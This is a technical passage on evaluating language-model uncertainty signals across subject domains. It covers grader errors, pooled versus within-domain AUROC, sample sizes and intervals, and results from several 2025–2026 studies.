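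Rare words can have the same effect because they can both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce its answer's overlap with the key. In a domain with long official names or technical terms, an especially unreliable grader could therefore make the uncertainty signal seem especially good.

### Picking the grader that flatters the signal

Because graders disagree, a researcher who tries several can choose the one that makes a favoured signal look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this deliberately for each of their signals. The table shows how often a signal ranked in the top three with the averaged judges and with the most favourable grader.

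| Signal | Averaged judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Sequence probability of the most likely answer | 38% | 69% |
| Semantic entropy, not length-normalised | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Perplexity can look like a mediocre signal or a strong one depending on the grader, even when the model and its answers stay the same. To prevent this, researchers can name the grader before they see the results and also report scores from at least one other grader.

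Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using several judges with different models and prompts, computing a signal's performance separately for each, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a signal's measured performance reached 0.04, an uncertainty of about 0.08 in either direction. Many published differences between signals are smaller than that. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten helped little further.

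Averaging the AUROC values across judges makes the result less dependent on any one judge, but it does not remove the effect of random mistakes. If every judge makes enough errors to lower AUROC from 0.85 to 0.80, the average is still 0.80. Taking a majority vote on each reply can reduce the number of grading errors. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 3% of replies, the majority will be wrong on only about 0.3%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because judges tend to get the same difficult replies wrong.

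Disagreement among the judges also helps to find bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA entries on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them, including the Sutherland and wild cat entries. In another faulty entry, the question was who had become prime minister of Canada "in November last year", with no year given.

### Objections to model judges

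The most serious worry is circularity, which can arise when the same model supplies the uncertainty signal and grades the answers. The model may be confident in a wrong answer and then mark it correct, which makes the signal look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect the effect to be small because good judges make few mistakes. Using a judge from a different model family is an easy precaution, although models trained on similar data can share misconceptions.

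A judge may also respond to style. Santilli and colleagues hypothesise, but did not test, that vocabulary or tone influences both a judge and a model's stated confidence. A reply's certain tone might then lead to both a more favourable grade and a higher confidence. Giving the judge only the final answer, without the percentage or any explanation, removes much of the opportunity for style to affect the grade.

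A judge that agrees with human graders on 97% of replies could still make all its mistakes in one subject, or all of them on answers given with high confidence. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge against people again for each new task or question set. Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human graders before choosing Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade AA-Omniscience, but they do not report the levels of agreement.

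Cost is a weaker objection to using a language model as a judge for trivia, because the judge reads a short text and writes only a few tokens. Ielanskyi and colleagues paid about $40 for all the grading in their study, with several judges per reply. Exact match is free and gives the same result every time, so it is still useful for multiple-choice questions and as a first pass, after which a judge grades only the unmatched replies.

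### How random errors change AUROC

Even when grading errors have nothing to do with the signal, they can create differences between domains. Let $A$ be the AUROC that perfect grades would give. Let $a$ be the share of answers graded wrong that are really right, and $b$ the share of answers graded right that are really wrong. Now draw one answer that the grader marked right and one that it marked wrong. There are three possibilities:

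- Both grades are correct, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The signal ranks the pair properly with probability $A$.
- Both grades are mistaken, with probability $ab$. The pair is the wrong way round, so the test records a success with probability $1-A$.
- One grade is mistaken, with probability $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$. Both answers are then really right or both really wrong, and the result is a coin toss.

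Adding these up gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=A(1-a)(1-b)+(1-A)ab+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(1-b)+b(1-a)\big]$$

which simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=A(1-a-b)+\frac{a+b}{2}$$

Santilli and colleagues derive the long form. The formula used earlier for mistakes in the answer key is the special case where $b$ is zero.

As with mistakes in the key, the loss depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a grader flips 3% of all grades at random. In a domain where the model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, both shares are 3%. In a domain where it gets 950 right, the grader wrongly rejects 28.5 right answers on average and correctly rejects 48.5 wrong ones, so $a$ is 28.5/77, or 37%. With a true AUROC of 0.85 throughout, the test would show:

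| Accuracy | $a$ | $b$ | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 37% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 3% | 3% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.8% | 0.81 |
| 95% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| 99% | 75% | 0.03% | 0.59 |

The grader causes the entire 0.11 gap between the domains with 50% and 95% accuracy, but a reader could easily mistake it for a failure of the signal in the easier domain. Very hard domains have the same problem, because a few wrongly accepted answers make up much of the small group of answers graded correct.

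Random errors also shrink the differences between signals, multiplying them by $1-a-b$. At 95% accuracy, a true lead of 0.10 for one signal over another becomes 0.06. The signals keep the same order on average as long as $a+b$ is below 1, but a small test is more likely to miss the difference.

Ielanskyi and colleagues publish a simpler formula, where $p$ is the probability that a grade is flipped:

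$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}=A(1-2p)+p$$

The simple formula follows from the general formula when $a=b=p$. The paper states that its derivation relies on balanced classes. With random flips, the two shares $a$ and $b$ are equal only when the model is right half the time. For a flip rate of 3%, the simple formula gives 0.83 at every accuracy, which hides the difference between domains.

OpenAI's checks of SimpleQA show how much accuracy matters in practice. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. The same kind of grader did much worse on the 1,000 answers by the third trainer mentioned earlier, who was usually right. It marked 56 of these answers wrong, of which 15 were grading mistakes, 13 were errors or incomplete answers by the trainer, and 28 were due to faults in the questions or the key.

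Grading mistakes alone account for 27% of the supposed errors. If a model were as accurate as this trainer and had a signal with a true AUROC of 0.85, these mistakes would lower the observed AUROC to 0.76. If the answers to the 28 faulty questions were also defensible, the observed AUROC would be 0.58.

### Auditing the grades

One overall accuracy figure for the grader is not enough to correct such errors, because $a$ and $b$ differ from domain to domain. An audit has to sample replies in every domain:

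1. Draw 50 answers graded right and 50 graded wrong at random from each domain. If a domain has fewer than about 100 answers graded wrong, read them all, since each one has a large effect on AUROC.
2. Hide the grade and the uncertainty score, and have two people decide independently whether each reply matches the key. Let them discuss their disagreements afterwards.
3. Check the key against a reliable source as a separate step, so that mistakes in the key don't pass for mistakes by the grader.
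4. Compute $a$ and $b$ for each domain. With 50 replies, an error share of 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.
5. Compare the misgraded answers with correctly graded ones that have the same true status. If they are longer, or if their confidence is systematically higher or lower, the errors are not random and the formula does not apply.
6. Read some of the replies graded not attempted as well. A model may have given the answer after first saying that it was unsure.

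If the errors do seem random, the true AUROC can be estimated by turning the formula around:

$$A=\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}}-\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)}{1-a-b}$$

The estimate is sensitive to errors in the audit when accuracy is high. For the domain with 95% accuracy and an observed AUROC of 0.72, using the true shares recovers an AUROC of 0.85, while an audit that put $a$ at 30% instead of 37% would give 0.82. If people have read every answer graded wrong, it is better to correct those grades directly and recompute AUROC.

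## Comparing domains without being misled

A researcher can compute AUROC and calibration on all the questions pooled together or on each domain separately. The pooled figures use more data, but they can make an uncertainty measure look good even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within any domain.

### An AUROC of 0.81 from the domain alone

Suppose a model answers 1,000 geography questions with 90% accuracy and 1,000 music questions with 30% accuracy. The signal gives every geography answer a confidence of 0.9 and every music answer 0.3. Within each domain all the answers tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Pooled together, the 1,200 right answers and 800 wrong ones form 960,000 pairs:

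| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Geography | 90,000 | Half (ties) |
| Music | Music | 210,000 | Half (ties) |
| Geography | Music | 630,000 | All |
| Music | Geography | 30,000 | None |

The pooled score is therefore

$$\frac{0.5\times(90{,}000+210{,}000)+630{,}000}{960{,}000}=\frac{780{,}000}{960{,}000}=0.81$$

More than two thirds of the pairs combine a geography answer with a music answer. The signal ranks 95% of those pairs correctly, simply because most of the right answers are about geography and most of the wrong ones are about music.

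Any pooled AUROC splits up in the same way. If $w$ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same domain, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ is the share of same-domain pairs ranked correctly and $A_{\text{cross}}$ the share of cross-domain pairs. With ten domains of equal size and accuracy, $w$ is only 10%, so the pooled score contains very little information about ranking within a subject.

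Accuracies can differ even more than in this example. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models got 2.5% of the commonsense questions wrong, 74% of the open-domain ones and 93% of the scientific ones. In a pool with equal numbers of each, a signal based only on the domain would reach an AUROC of 0.91.

The geography and music signal is also perfectly calibrated, overall and in each domain. Its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for a constant confidence of 0.6. Of the scores discussed so far, only the AUROC within each domain shows that the signal can't pick out individual errors.

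### When pooling hides a good signal

Pooling can also make a signal look worse than it is. Suppose the model gets half the questions right in each of two domains. In law, right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8. In sport, the values are 0.6 and 0.5. The signal separates right from wrong perfectly within each domain, but it gives higher confidence to wrong answers about law than to right answers about sport. These misordered pairs make up a quarter of all pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

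Medical statisticians know both effects from studies that combine patients from several hospitals. Janes, Longton and Pepe show that a pooled ROC curve overstates how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones when the share of sick patients varies between hospitals, and understates it when that share is constant and only the typical test result varies.

A similar problem may explain a result in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which divided its data into five parts and scored each part with detectors trained on the other four. On long-text questions, the Gated Hybrid detector had the highest average AUROC across the five parts, 0.731. When the paper pooled the same predictions, Gated Hybrid's AUROC fell to 0.688 and another method came first. Separately trained detectors can score on slightly different scales, which matters only when answers from different parts are compared,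 as they are in the pooled AUROC.

Pooling domains can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a signal gives every answer a confidence of 70%, and the model is right 90% of the time in one domain and 50% in another of equal size. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though the confidence is 20 points too low in the first domain and 20 points too high in the second. Someone who asks only about the second domain will find half the answers wrong, whereas a confidence of 70% implies an error rate of 30%.

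### Rankings that change when the data are pooled

In an appendix to *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) argue that pooled AUROC should not be used as a summary at all. They tested uncertainty signals for models that accept sound and images, on a benchmark with four parts: audio, vision, and two that combine them, one with multiple-choice answers and one with open answers. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to over 80%. The parts differ in medium and format, not in subject, but the arithmetic of pooling AUROC across them is the same as for subject domains.

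| Model | Signal | Pooled AUROC | Average over the four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Spread of the sampled answers | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Match between reasoning and input | 0.612 | 0.610 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Probability stated by the model | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Trained score based on the reasoning | 0.650 | 0.660 |

For both models, the signal with the higher pooled score has the lower average across the parts. The leads of 0.008 and 0.004 in the last column are too small to mean much, but MiniCPM's stated probability leads by 0.048 in the pooled score and loses that lead in the average. MiniCPM stated higher probabilities in the parts where it succeeded more often, which raises the pooled score but not the score within any one part.

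Ghinassi and colleagues still use pooled scores for some comparisons between two signals, reasoning that difficulty affects both and its effect largely cancels. The effect cancels only if both signals follow the difficulty of the parts equally closely, and the MiniCPM rows show that this isn't safe to assume.

The alternative is to count only pairs from the same domain. If domain $d$ has $n_{R,d}$ right answers, $n_{W,d}$ wrong ones and an AUROC of $A_d$, the combined within-domain score is

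$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_d n_{R,d}\,n_{W,d}\,A_d}{\sum_d n_{R,d}\,n_{W,d}}$$

This gives the most weight to large domains with accuracy near 50%. In the first example, music would count for 70% and geography for 30%. Ghinassi and colleagues instead give each part equal weight. That treats all subjects as equally important, but a domain with three errors affects the result as much as one with three hundred. Janes and Pepe, in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, likewise average the ROC curves within groups. They used the method to measure how well a blood test detects prostate cancer after allowing for age.

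### Predicting errors without looking at the model

A signal can rely on the subject of a question, as Kossen and colleagues suspected trained classifiers do. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to measure how much of a classifier's success comes from the question and how much from the model's own state.

Seo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 8B answer factual questions and trained a small neural network to predict whether each answer was correct from the model's hidden state at the start of the answer. They then trained the same kind of network on the output of sBERT, a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. Because sBERT receives only the question, this second network can learn that Llama tends to fail on certain subjects or formats, but not whether Llama has a particular fact. They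 call the second network's score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), subtract it from the first network's score, and attribute the remainder to the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

The AQE, measured as AUROC, ranged from 0.67 on Mintaka to 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of template questions covering 31 domains. Earlier papers reported AUROC above 0.80 for predicting errors on some of these sets, but a predictor with no access to the model achieves much of that performance.

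Not all of this comes from real differences in knowledge. One ParaRel question asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, and the answer key lists only physics, although Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine. If grading errors like this are common for one type of question, a network can learn to predict "wrong" from the type alone.

To remove the domain shortcut, Seo and colleagues trained the networks on 15 ParaRel domains and tested them on the other 16. They also repeated the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

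| ParaRel, AUROC | Same domains in training and test | New domains in test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, question only (AQE) | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3 8B, hidden state | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B, question only (AQE) | 0.860 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3 70B, hidden state | 0.899 | 0.687 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.15 |

On new domains, the question-only network does little better than chance, and the hidden-state network's score drops by about 0.2. A simpler signal uses the probabilities of the first token when Llama had to answer in one word, and its score rose from 0.692 to 0.731 for the 8B model. This signal is a single number, which can carry little information about the subject, so it offers less of a shortcut to learn.

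The subtraction assumes that the two sources of information are additive and that sBERT contains almost no knowledge of its own. The sources may overlap, because a model's internal uncertainty about opera also reflects that the question is about opera, and the subtraction counts all of the overlap as part of the AQE. Even a small encoder like sBERT may also register that a name is obscure, and obscurity predicts errors within a domain as well as between domains.

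Seo and colleagues also conclude that hidden-state networks use more information about the model once the shortcuts are gone, because the difference between their score and the score from the question alone grows. This may partly be an effect of the scale. When the question alone gives 0.826, only 0.174 remains to be gained. As a share of the remaining distance to 1, the gain changes little, from 35% on familiar domains to 30% on new ones for the 8B network, and from 28% to 33% for the 70B network. Testing on new domains also gives the network unfamiliar inputs as well as removing the shortcut, so the whole drop can't be attributed to shortcuts.

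### When the subject should count

Information about the subject is still useful. An operator who uses the geography and music signal to answer only geography questions raises accuracy from 60% to 90% while still answering half of all questions. Users benefit even if the signal can't pick out the errors within geography. Jackson and colleagues also argue for paying attention to subjects. In their test, models from three different companies led in different domains, so they recommend choosing a model for the intended use rather than by its overall score.

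But an operator can get the same benefit from a list of accuracies by subject, without any uncertainty signal. Such a list has limits. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak in history but knows a lot about Abraham Lincoln. A signal based on the subject would reject the model's correct answers about Lincoln along with its mistakes about other historical figures. A service that answers only legal questions also has no cross-domain pairs to compare.

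A pooled score also depends on the mix of questions. If the first example had 100 music questions instead of 1,000, the pooled AUROC would drop from 0.81 to 0.69 with no change in the model or the signal. A pooled score can therefore support a claim about ordinary use only if the test has roughly the same mix of questions that users ask.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The signal helps choose which answers to check in a mixed stream | Pooled AUROC or risk-coverage curve, with a realistic mix of subjects |
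| The signal finds errors among questions on one subject | AUROC within that domain |
| The signal works better in law than in music | Both domain scores, with an interval for the difference |
| "70% sure" means the same in every subject | Calibration within each domain |
| The signal reflects what the model knows, not only what the question is about | Within-domain AUROC and a question-only baseline |

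### Why the number of errors matters

Splitting a test into domains leaves less data for each score. The precision of AUROC depends mostly on the number of right answers or the number of wrong answers, whichever is smaller, so the total number of questions is a poor guide to it.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave the usual formula for the standard error. They were studying how well radiologists tell abnormal scans from normal ones, and wrong answers take the place of abnormal scans here. For an AUROC of $A$ with $n_W$ wrong and $n_R$ right answers,

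$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_W-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_R-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_W\,n_R}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than a random right answer. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than two random right answers. The common approximations $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$ make it possible to calculate the standard error before collecting any data.

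Take a domain with 250 questions, 20 errors and an AUROC of 0.75. Then $Q_1$ is 0.600, $Q_2$ is 0.643, and

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1875+19\times0.0375+229\times0.0804}{20\times230}}=0.065$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.62 to 0.88. That covers everything from a weak signal to a very good one. Adding more questions that the model answers correctly would hardly help, since even an unlimited number of right answers would only lower the standard error to 0.063. More errors make a large difference:

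| Errors among 250 answers | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 0.13 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.09 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 92% | 0.065 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 80% | 0.042 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| 125 | 50% | 0.031 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* has 250 questions per domain, and the median number of errors across its 198 combinations of model and domain is 20. Twenty-eight combinations have fewer than ten errors, and at least one has only two. As models improve, they make fewer errors, so a fixed set of questions gives less precise domain scores.

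When questions are too hard, there are few right answers to compare with the wrong ones. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested four signals on 200 TriviaQA questions with two small models, which answered 12 and 5 of them correctly. On one model, a comparison of wording that takes little compute scored 0.836 and semantic entropy scored 0.691. Intervals across the study were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide, and no signal was distinguishable from the others.

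The formula is a fairly reliable approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a standard error calculated from the full data for forty drug-discovery tests. The two agreed closely, though least well in the tests where the rarer group had only 8 and 16 members.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The bootstrap gives an interval for AUROC without assuming a formula. A program draws answers at random from the domain, with replacement, until it has as many as the original data, then computes AUROC on them. It repeats this at least a thousand times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

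When a domain has few errors, bootstrap intervals can be far too narrow, because resampling can only reuse the errors already in the sample. In the *Atlas*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 in applied and professional subjects and 0.485 in natural science, where the interval ran only from 0.470 to 0.497. The natural science numbers are consistent with every error having the highest confidence and about 3% of the right answers having less. In that case, no resample could include an error with lower confidence, so none could have an AUROC above 0.5. Even if a model gives lower confidence to 30% of its errors in the long run, there is a 17% chance that a sample of five errors will include none of them.

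Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) point out in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* that simple intervals for benchmark scores treat questions as independent, although questions on related subjects draw on overlapping knowledge. Their paper deals with accuracy, but the same problem applies to AUROC. The bootstrap should therefore resample questions from the same source page as a group.

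### How many questions a comparison takes

Two domains have different questions, so their errors of measurement are independent and the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in AUROC between two domains at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs a standard error of at most the difference divided by 2.8. For a difference of 0.05, the limit is 0.018. With AUROC around 0.75, meeting it takes about 1,500 questions per domain if the model's accuracy is 50%. At 90% accuracy it takes about 5,300, because the model gets only 530 of them wrong. A difference of 0.10 needs a quarter as many questions.

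Comparing two signals in one domain takes fewer questions than comparing two domains, because both signals score the same answers and share much of the noise. Scores for law and music can't be paired this way because they come from different questions. Ghinassi and colleagues found a difference of 0.016 between two signals on about 3,000 questions, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.025, even though the signals' separate intervals overlapped. These were pooled scores, so the earlier objection applies to the size of the difference, but pairing still improves precision.

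Few existing question sets are large enough to detect small differences between subjects. SimpleQA Verified, for example, has roughly 50 history questions and 180 politics questions. If a model answers half of each correctly and its uncertainty measure has an AUROC of 0.75 in both subjects, the standard errors are 0.070 for history and 0.036 for politics. The two AUROCs would have to differ by more than 0.15 for the difference to be statistically significant. If the model answers 80% of the history questions correctly, it makes only ten errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the history AUROC runs from 0.56 to 0.94.

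Refusals can further reduce the number of answers in each domain. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified when it was not instructed to guess. At that rate, about nine history answers would be left to analyse.

The public part of AA-Omniscience is a tenth of the whole, or about 100 questions per domain and 14 per topic. Jackson and colleagues chose these questions so that overall results would match those of the full set, but they warn that results for single domains or topics are not reliable. At 40% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.75 from 100 questions has a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.84. With all 1,000 questions in a domain, the interval narrows to 0.72 to 0.78.

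Calibration scores have a small-sample problem too, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy inflate ECE when bins contain few questions. For a perfectly calibrated signal with all confidences close to 50%, and ten bins with equal numbers of questions, the expected ECE is about 0.19 for 50 history questions and 0.09 for 180 politics questions. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model is worse calibrated about history. The signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy doesn't have this bias, but its margin of error for 50 questions is still about plus or minus 14 points.

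### Fifteen comparisons at once

Six domains form 15 pairs. If an uncertainty measure works equally well in all of them, a researcher who tests every pair at the 5% level should expect 0.75 false differences on average. The gap between the best and worst domains is especially misleading. If the true AUROC is 0.75 in every domain and each score has a standard error of 0.065, that gap will average about 0.16 by chance.

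The *Atlas* used Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons. The researcher sorts the 15 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Only the differences before that point count as significant, and in the *Atlas* there were four. A researcher who names a single comparison before seeing the data, such as law against music, doesn't need the correction, but one who picks the largest gap afterwards does, even if they test only that gap.

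### How to report a comparison

A report that follows these steps lets readers judge whether a difference between domains is real:

1. Give the number of questions, the accuracy and the number of errors for each domain, along with refusals and missing scores. State who assigned the domain labels, and audit the grades separately in each domain.
2. Give the AUROC within each domain. If a single summary is necessary, combine the domain scores and state the weights. Report the pooled score as well if the signal is meant for a mixed stream of questions.
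3. Give mean confidence minus accuracy for each domain, with a calibration curve where there are enough answers to fill the bins. Leave out calibration for signals that have no probability scale.
4. Put a 95% interval on every domain score. With fewer than about 20 errors or 20 right answers, check the bootstrap against the Hanley-McNeil formula, show the wider interval and don't rank the domain.
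5. Add a baseline based only on the domain. Estimate each domain's accuracy on half of the questions, use it as the confidence for every answer in the other half, and compute the pooled AUROC. A signal that scores no higher than this baseline may still rank answers well within domains, so the comparison has to appear beside the within-domain scores. For a trained classifier, a question-only network like the one Seo and colleagues used is a stricter baseline.
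6. Test the differences between domains directly and correct for the number of comparisons. Two intervals that overlap can still belong to significantly different scores, and a significant result in one domain beside a non-significant one in another doesn't show that the two differ.
7. Repeat the comparison by answer type. Seo and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B answered 73% of Mintaka's yes-or-no questions correctly and 40% of its numerical ones. In a domain with equal numbers of both, a signal based only on the answer type would have an AUROC of 0.67. Counting only pairs with the same domain and the same answer type removes this effect. In a small domain too few pairs will remain, as with the 50 history questions in SimpleQA Verified, of which perhaps 11 ask for a date. The researcher can then at least compare answer types over the whole set and check whether the domain with the weak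 score has an unusual share of the difficult ones.

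## What tests have found, domain by domain

Models' accuracy differs widely between subjects, and calibration tends to be worst where accuracy is lowest. Discrimination, meaning how well an uncertainty measure separates right answers from wrong ones, may also differ between subjects, but which subjects rank highest changes with the measure, the question format and the model.

### Six groups of MMLU questions

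*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, by Jon-Paul Cacioli, provides the most extensive evidence on discrimination. It tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on 1,500 four-option MMLU questions from six groups of subjects. The prompt asked for a letter and a stated confidence but no reasoning.

| Subject group | Mean AUROC | Models for which it ranked first | Models for which it ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
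| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The top and bottom of this order are stable. When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the applied group, which includes law, medicine and accounting, came first every time. Formal reasoning was in the bottom two in 93% of the draws and natural science in 92%. After correction for the 15 comparisons between groups, the applied group was significantly ahead of every group except factual recall. No other pair differed significantly, so the order of the middle groups is uncertain.

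Results for single models are much less reliable. Cacioli split the questions into random halves and computed each model's six scores on both. The median correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.16, whereas overall AUROC had a correlation of 0.87 across models. Half the questions are therefore enough to show which models discriminate well, but they provide very little evidence about the subjects in which a particular model does so. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.539 in formal reasoning, with an interval from 0.452 to 0.631.

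One model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered the same 598 questions twice, three months apart. Its AUROC was higher in the humanities than in applied subjects both times (0.818 against 0.602, then 0.792 against 0.639), so random variation in its replies is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of questions still could, because the first humanities score is based on only three wrong answers.

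The groups are also somewhat arbitrary. AUROC scores for two subjects in the same group were no more closely correlated than scores for subjects in different groups, with an average correlation of 0.17 in both cases. If "applied knowledge" were a real category for these models, a model with a high AUROC in one applied subject should tend to have a high one in the others. The finding is thus about these particular groups of MMLU questions and may not hold for other professional or scientific questions.

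Accuracy does not explain how the groups rank by AUROC. Mean accuracy ranged from 82.8% in the applied group to 92.2% in the humanities, but within models, the correlation between a group's accuracy and its AUROC was 0.01.

### Better doubt or fewer errors

A new model can have a higher AUROC than its predecessor because it is less confident in its remaining errors, or because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the old score. To distinguish the two, the *Atlas* takes the questions that an earlier model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70 and examines the later model's responses to them.

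| Earlier and later model | AUROC | Confident errors of the earlier model | Share the later model corrected | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 0.565, 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.708, 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 0.798, 0.792 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 0.716, 0.734 | 160 | 38% | −2.0 points |

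Google's Gemma improved mainly because it learned the answers. On the 32 questions that Gemma 3 got right and Gemma 4 got wrong, Gemma 4's mean confidence was still 90.8. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 corrected far fewer errors, but its confidence fell on those that remained. Some of that drop could be a statistical effect of choosing questions on which the earlier model was very confident. But the same selection produced no drop between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, so the effect is probably small.

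Opus 4.5's confidence also fell by 7.8 points on the questions where it corrected its answer, almost exactly as much as on those it still got wrong. It seems to have become better at recognising difficult questions, but there is no sign that it became better at telling which of its answers to them were right.

If a model's AUROC in law rises after an update, the new version may only know more law, and a lawyer may find its remaining errors no easier to detect than before.

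### Token entropy in 14 subjects

Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, measured uncertainty without asking the model to state it. They used the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at the point where it gives its answer, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one token. They tested this measure on the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU in which most questions have ten options. The table shows AUROC for some of the subjects.

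| Subject | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Mistral Small 24B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Economics | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Psychology | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Health | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Philosophy | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Physics | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Law | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
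| History | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| All 14 subjects | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Entropy predicts errors better in biology than in mathematics for every model, with scores 0.10 to 0.18 higher. The paper reports no confidence intervals, but it uses 717 biology questions and 1,351 mathematics questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors in subjects that depend on knowledge and fails in those that depend on reasoning, citing Phi-4's scores of 0.73 in biology and 0.55 in mathematics. But entropy's score for Qwen 72B in mathematics was also 0.73, so it does not fail in mathematics for every model.

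To test whether the need for reasoning explains the differences between subjects, the researchers had a large Mistral model judge whether each question required it. AUROC was higher on the questions that did not, but only by 0.03 to 0.07. The judge placed about half of the philosophy questions and 90% of the engineering questions in the reasoning group. For Qwen 72B, where the AUROC difference was 0.03, going from half to 90% reasoning questions would lower a subject's AUROC by only about 0.01, while the model's scores for the 14 subjects span 0.16. Unless the judge's labels were very poor, the need for reasoning explains little of the variation between subjects.

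Law was the worst subject for Phi-4 and Qwen 1.5B and the second worst for Qwen 72B, but the *Atlas* placed it in the group with the best discrimination. The *Atlas* used stated confidence, four answer options and mostly newer models, and it combined law with medicine and accounting. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. Computing both signals on the same answers to the same law questions would help narrow down the cause.

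### Open-ended trivia by topic

Few researchers have reported, topic by topic, how well a signal separates correct from incorrect answers on trivia questions without answer options. Cacioli (2026) did so in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* for 5,000 TriviaQA questions and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the length-normalised probability of the answer as the signal. The four topics were history and politics (1,248 questions), arts and literature (1,167), geography (667), and science and technology (634). About a quarter of the questions fitted none of them.

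Cacioli measured how much the signal reveals about correctness as

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence, and $I$ is the part of it that the confidence removes. The ratio is 0 for a useless signal and 1 for one that settles the matter. Over all topics it ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3, and the corresponding AUROC values were 0.760 and 0.847. For all four models, the ratio was lowest in science and technology.

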